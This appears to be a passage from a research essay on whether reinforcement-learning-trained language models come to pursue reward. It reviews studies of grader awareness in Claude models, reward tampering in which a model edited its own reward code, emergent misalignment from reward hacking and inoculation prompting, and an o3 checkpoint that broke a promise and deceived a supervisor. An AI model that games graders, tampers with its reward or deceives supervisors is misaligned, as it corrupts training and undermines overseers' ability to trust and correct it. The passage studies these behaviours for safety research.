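If a model can act on its beliefs about graders without mentioning them, researchers need to look at its internal activity. Anthropic did so for two Claude models and reported the results in system cards, which developers publish to describe how they tested a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor of internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading in these episodes.

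According to the card for Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit, and this difference grew over training. When Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to weaken its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

By the standard in the section on as-if maximization, the procedural reading requires an internal state that tracks how much reward each action would bring and that changes the network's choice when someone alters it. The Fable 5 result meets the second requirement, because changing the state changed the behaviour. But the state tracked whether a grader was present and how exploitable the environment was. A reward maximizer would use this information, but it is not an estimate of the reward each action would earn.

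Weakening the representation also had modest effects. It mainly reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious rise in misaligned behaviour. The model usually seemed to only passively expect that someone would grade it, though in some cases it appeared to be acting to satisfy the grader. The representation was less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

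### Results on the other side

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks whose rewards it could game, starting with flattery and moving on to more serious cheating. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. A version not trained on the gameable tasks never did.

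People on both sides of the debate cite this result. Training that rewarded flattery and petty cheating led to a new, more serious kind of cheating that had not been rewarded. But this was very rare, even though the training had encouraged gaming at every stage and the environment made tampering easy. Claude models have become far more capable since 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would do it.

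Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that the reward alone does not determine what a model learns from cheating. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic knew to be vulnerable to cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming, including being more willing to cooperate with people who had harmful aims.

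The researchers then changed one line of the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The reward and the cheating were the same with and without the line, but the models generalized very differently.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training a network on a reward simply makes it pursue that reward. It fits Turner's view that an update strengthens whatever the network was computing when it acted. The network earned its reward by doing something that it represented as forbidden without the line and as allowed with it.

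Inoculation prompting does not show that the model stopped following the grader. The model might still do whatever earns reward but no longer treat this as a conflict with its developers' wishes. Measuring the grader gap with and without the extra line would help settle this. Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as a partial remedy that can still lead to bad generalization.

Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model, the late o3 checkpoint showed no misaligned behaviour or reasoning when Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests of general misalignment on it. They also report that successful cheating remained very rare in the part of o3's training they studied. A model can therefore come to pay close attention to its grader without much successful cheating or becoming broadly malicious.

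### Habits or pursuit

Some critics of the reward-seeking account argue from everyday experience. People who use current models for hours a day find that the models mostly do what they are asked, even when a system focused on the grader would waste time looking for a hidden answer key. The faults these users notice look more like fixed habits. A model may keep using a phrase after the user has explained why it is irritating and the model has agreed. A model pursuing the user's approval would stop. A habit that once earned reward can persist without any goal behind it, as Turner's account would predict.

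Contrastive fine-tuning can distinguish a fixed habit from pursuit of the grader's approval, because a fixed habit would give a gap of zero. The late checkpoint's style and honesty changed when its information about the grader changed, so it was not just repeating what had earned reward before. Some critics accept this but argue that models pursue a grader's approval mainly in situations that resemble graded training tasks, and switch to ordinary helpfulness in conversation with a person. Long autonomous runs with few human checks may resemble training more than short exchanges do, which could explain why users' reports of cheating vary widely.

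The evidence from deployment fits this view but is limited. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns from public use. These figures exclude cases where a model acted on an expectation it didn't put into words. Højmark and colleagues designed their measure for a stated range of tasks, mostly short programming problems, and don't claim that it describes a model's behavior in all settings.

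If the critics are right, "maximizes reward" could be a fairly good as-if description of a model on a programming benchmark and a poor one of the same model in a discussion about software design. One could test this by giving the two fine-tuned copies the same request, once as a graded exercise and once as a message from a colleague, and comparing the gap between the copies in each case.

### Reward as an end or a means

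The grader gap does not show why a model follows its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect some other goal from further training, like the robot that scores well so it can keep caring about trash. Both kinds of model have a large gap, because both change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change. They would differ where no grader is watching, or where a grader can no longer affect them. The model that values approval would then have nothing to pursue, while the other could pursue its hidden goal.

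A reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* and one of the researchers behind it disagreed about how to interpret the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour. The reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not give itself away by following such an obvious hint, so the behaviour suggested a simple interest in reward. The researcher replied that nothing in training up to that point had discouraged obvious cheating, so a model with a hidden goal would have had little reason to hold back, and it might have expected OpenAI to deploy it anyway. The researcher did not think this model was pursuing a long-term plan, but thought its reasoning was too tangled to rule out either motive.

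The difference matters for safety training because, if training only teaches a model what graders reward in a few more situations, its behaviour will improve in those situations but may not change elsewhere. Results for the released o3 are consistent with this, since its behaviour improved greatly on the test with falsified reports but worsened on the quiz.

### Turner's predictions

None of these results meets the conditions under which Turner said in 2025 that he would be wrong. The o3 checkpoints neither altered their reward nor deceived whatever assigned it. The late checkpoint broke a promise, but the supervisor it deceived had no influence over its reward. The model in Denison and colleagues' experiment did tamper with its reward, but only 0.14% of the time, far below the 70% Turner specified, and its training had taught it to game rewards.

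His broader claim from 2022, that reward will generally not become an agent's primary target, looks weaker. When the late checkpoint had read documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty, it gave up the task in about nine cases out of ten, although the leadership wanted the task finished. His original test was whether an agent would choose reward without the task over the task without reward, and this result comes close to that. However, the model chose between approval and a task in only one kind of situation, and it had only read about the grader, so the experiment involved no actual reward.

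The result also concerns a pretrained model that had not yet had safety training, and Turner's 2022 argument did not cover pretrained models. The rise across o3's checkpoints would be expected if reinforcement learning strengthened a concept of reward that the model already had, but it could also have arisen if reinforcement learning taught the model about graders from scratch, or if the model had learned from its pretraining text that AI systems chase reward. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so their experiment cannot separate these causes.
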